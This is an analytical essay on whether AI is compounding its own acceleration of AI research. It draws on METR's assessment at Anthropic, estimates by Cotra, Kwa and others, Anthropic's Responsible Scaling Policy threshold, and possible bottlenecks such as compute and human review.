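To estimate whether the gains compound, Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, 15% per point would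 make research about four times as productive, compared with about 2.4 times at 9%.

The paper concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger, and it doesn't rule out such acceleration in the near future. It calls its calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the calculation relies on engineers' reports, which are weak evidence. The paper is dated 15 September 2026, seven weeks before much better data on one company appeared.

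### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Those data are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

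The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's broader judgement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

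The result relies partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. From the released models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had otherwise not changed.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. The speed-up was 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document published with the model in September, according to thezvi, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer unreleased models. The estimates therefore rose as Anthropic and METR added data, which is weaker evidence that the rate is rising than measurements of separate periods would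 be.

Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it stresses that this number is very uncertain.

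If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it contributed 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level.

Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the help came from AI assisting people, and less from fully autonomous work. An engineer who asks Claude to write an experiment and then interprets the result is not using automated search. METR's finding is therefore strong evidence that AI feeds back into AI development, but it does not measure how much automated search contributes. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

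Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. It also says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about them.

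ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them would give competitors a roadmap. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

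METR publicly criticised Anthropic even though Anthropic had given it access, which counts in METR's favour. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public document understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

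### A faster rate and a rising rate

Even an exact measurement of 2 would not prove that gains compound. A company whose rate of progress doubles on the first day of a year and stays there makes two years of progress at its old rate in that year. So does a company that starts the year at its old rate and speeds up steadily to three times that rate on the last day, but only this second company is still accelerating. To tell them apart, METR would need to measure the rate over several shorter periods, but its interval for the whole year already runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

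A single new technique can also speed up AI progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that technique, and progress would have sped up even if AI had given them no help.

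METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, using that period as the baseline overstates the recent speedup.

### Easily verified tasks and real work

The most important caveat is METR's warning that the index may overstate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify. Verifier's law predicts this bias, because the tasks on which models improve fastest are also the easiest to put into a benchmark. A model could gain points twice as fast without getting any better at choosing research questions.

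Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a difference between narrow and broad capabilities. AI systems might become much better at optimising AI software while improving slowly at most other valuable work. The feedback loop could still be strong, because it depends only on the abilities that help find better algorithms. But if AI improves only at some kinds of algorithmic work, the other kinds will eventually limit the loop.

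Data from OpenAI suggest that benchmark scores may be improving faster than practical research ability. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tracks the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success in the company's own work. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than in AI 2027, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, or in extrapolations of METR's benchmark results. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

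Naam published this in November, after METR's assessment, though he had made a similar argument in September. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published comparable detail, so his findings do not contradict METR's. Both could be right if models are improving quickly on well-specified tasks and slowly on messy ones. His evidence counts against compounding in particular because it concerns research tasks inside an AI company, which would have to speed up for the gains to compound. However, it covers only about four months.

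METR's tests of public models do not settle whether the gains compound. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly but getting harder to measure.

### The case for faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

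Her argument starts from the fact that capabilities grow through better software and through more training compute. Let *s* be the earlier growth rate from software and *h* the earlier growth rate from computing. If total growth doubles while *h* stays the same, growth from software has to rise to

2(*s* + *h*) − *h* = 2*s* + *h*,

which is 2 + *h*/*s* times its old rate. If computing used to contribute half as much as software, software progress must now be 2.5 times as fast. If the two contributed equally, it must be 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

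Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.

This step depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour. If the rate of discovery is proportional to labour raised to the power *w*, the required speed-up in labour is:

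| Importance of labour, *w* | To double software progress | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 times | 27 times |
| 1/2 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2/3 | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. She estimates that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up in labour is perhaps 10 times, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

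She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report much the same number. In informal polls, people using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity is different from the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The match with Cotra's estimate is also less impressive because her method could have produced almost any number from 3 to 27.

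A tenfold speed-up would also require AI to help with almost everything researchers do. If AI made each task it helped with 50 times as fast, it would have to help with about 92% of their work. AI could reach that share by assisting constantly, but in Anthropic's index Claude leads only about a quarter of the work, and McCandlish says that METR found AI unable to make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

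Kwa (2026), also at METR, makes a more modest estimate based on the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did 8 times as much research. But under every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which may be wrong, since AI models can easily write long code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and no one else had checked the mathematics.

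The staff's answers do suggest how Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion could soon change. At their threshold of a 15% gain per point on the capabilities index, research productivity doubles after about five points. If the newest internal model really did double productivity and scored less than five points above Mythos 5, the feedback loop would have passed that threshold. However, the doubling would have to be in the company's research as a whole, and the polls measured only how productive people felt.

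If the loop has passed the threshold, progress could become very fast. Cotra says that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates Anthropic's automation data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining work will be no harder to automate than the work already automated, which is doubtful if companies start with the tasks that are easiest to verify.

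These forecasts deserve some weight because recent progress has also surprised cautious forecasters. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." As Cotra explains, the company reaches it when two conditions hold. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development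 more closely.

Anthropic said in the documents for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

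The published estimates are too close to the threshold to settle the question. The central estimate is a 1.9-fold acceleration, or about 1.7-fold from AI's contribution alone. METR measured this acceleration relative to the average rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had sustained a rate faster than that average before AI contributed much, the policy's ratio would be lower than 1.9.

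### Inputs that stay fixed

A shortage of one input matters most when others cannot replace it. Suppose AI gives a laboratory the equivalent of 10 times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments. Under Cotra's assumption that researchers and chips are equally important, the laboratory makes discoveries about 3.2 times as fast, because the researchers can choose their experiments more carefully. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing and the chips are already fully used, the laboratory makes discoveries no faster.

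Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could have this effect: human labour for the parts of research that AI cannot do, chips for experiments, chips for running the AI researchers, data, and computing for the final training run. They note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growth in computing, and that shortages of power or capital could slow that growth. However, these inputs need not stay fixed. If better AI increases a company's revenue, the company can buy more chips and data.

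METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. This is the best evidence published from outside the company, but METR has little confidence in this finding. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

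Twelve months is also too short for some limits to appear. If the delay is as long as it was for Google's Trillium chip, an improvement AI makes to a chip design today may not help train a model until 2028 or later. Over the next year, any compounding would have to come almost entirely from software running on chips that are already designed.

Human judgement could limit progress before chips do. An AI laboratory might keep up its pace by reviewing less, as one software company did. But if it caught a mistaken conclusion late, it would have to repeat the later experiments that relied on that conclusion.
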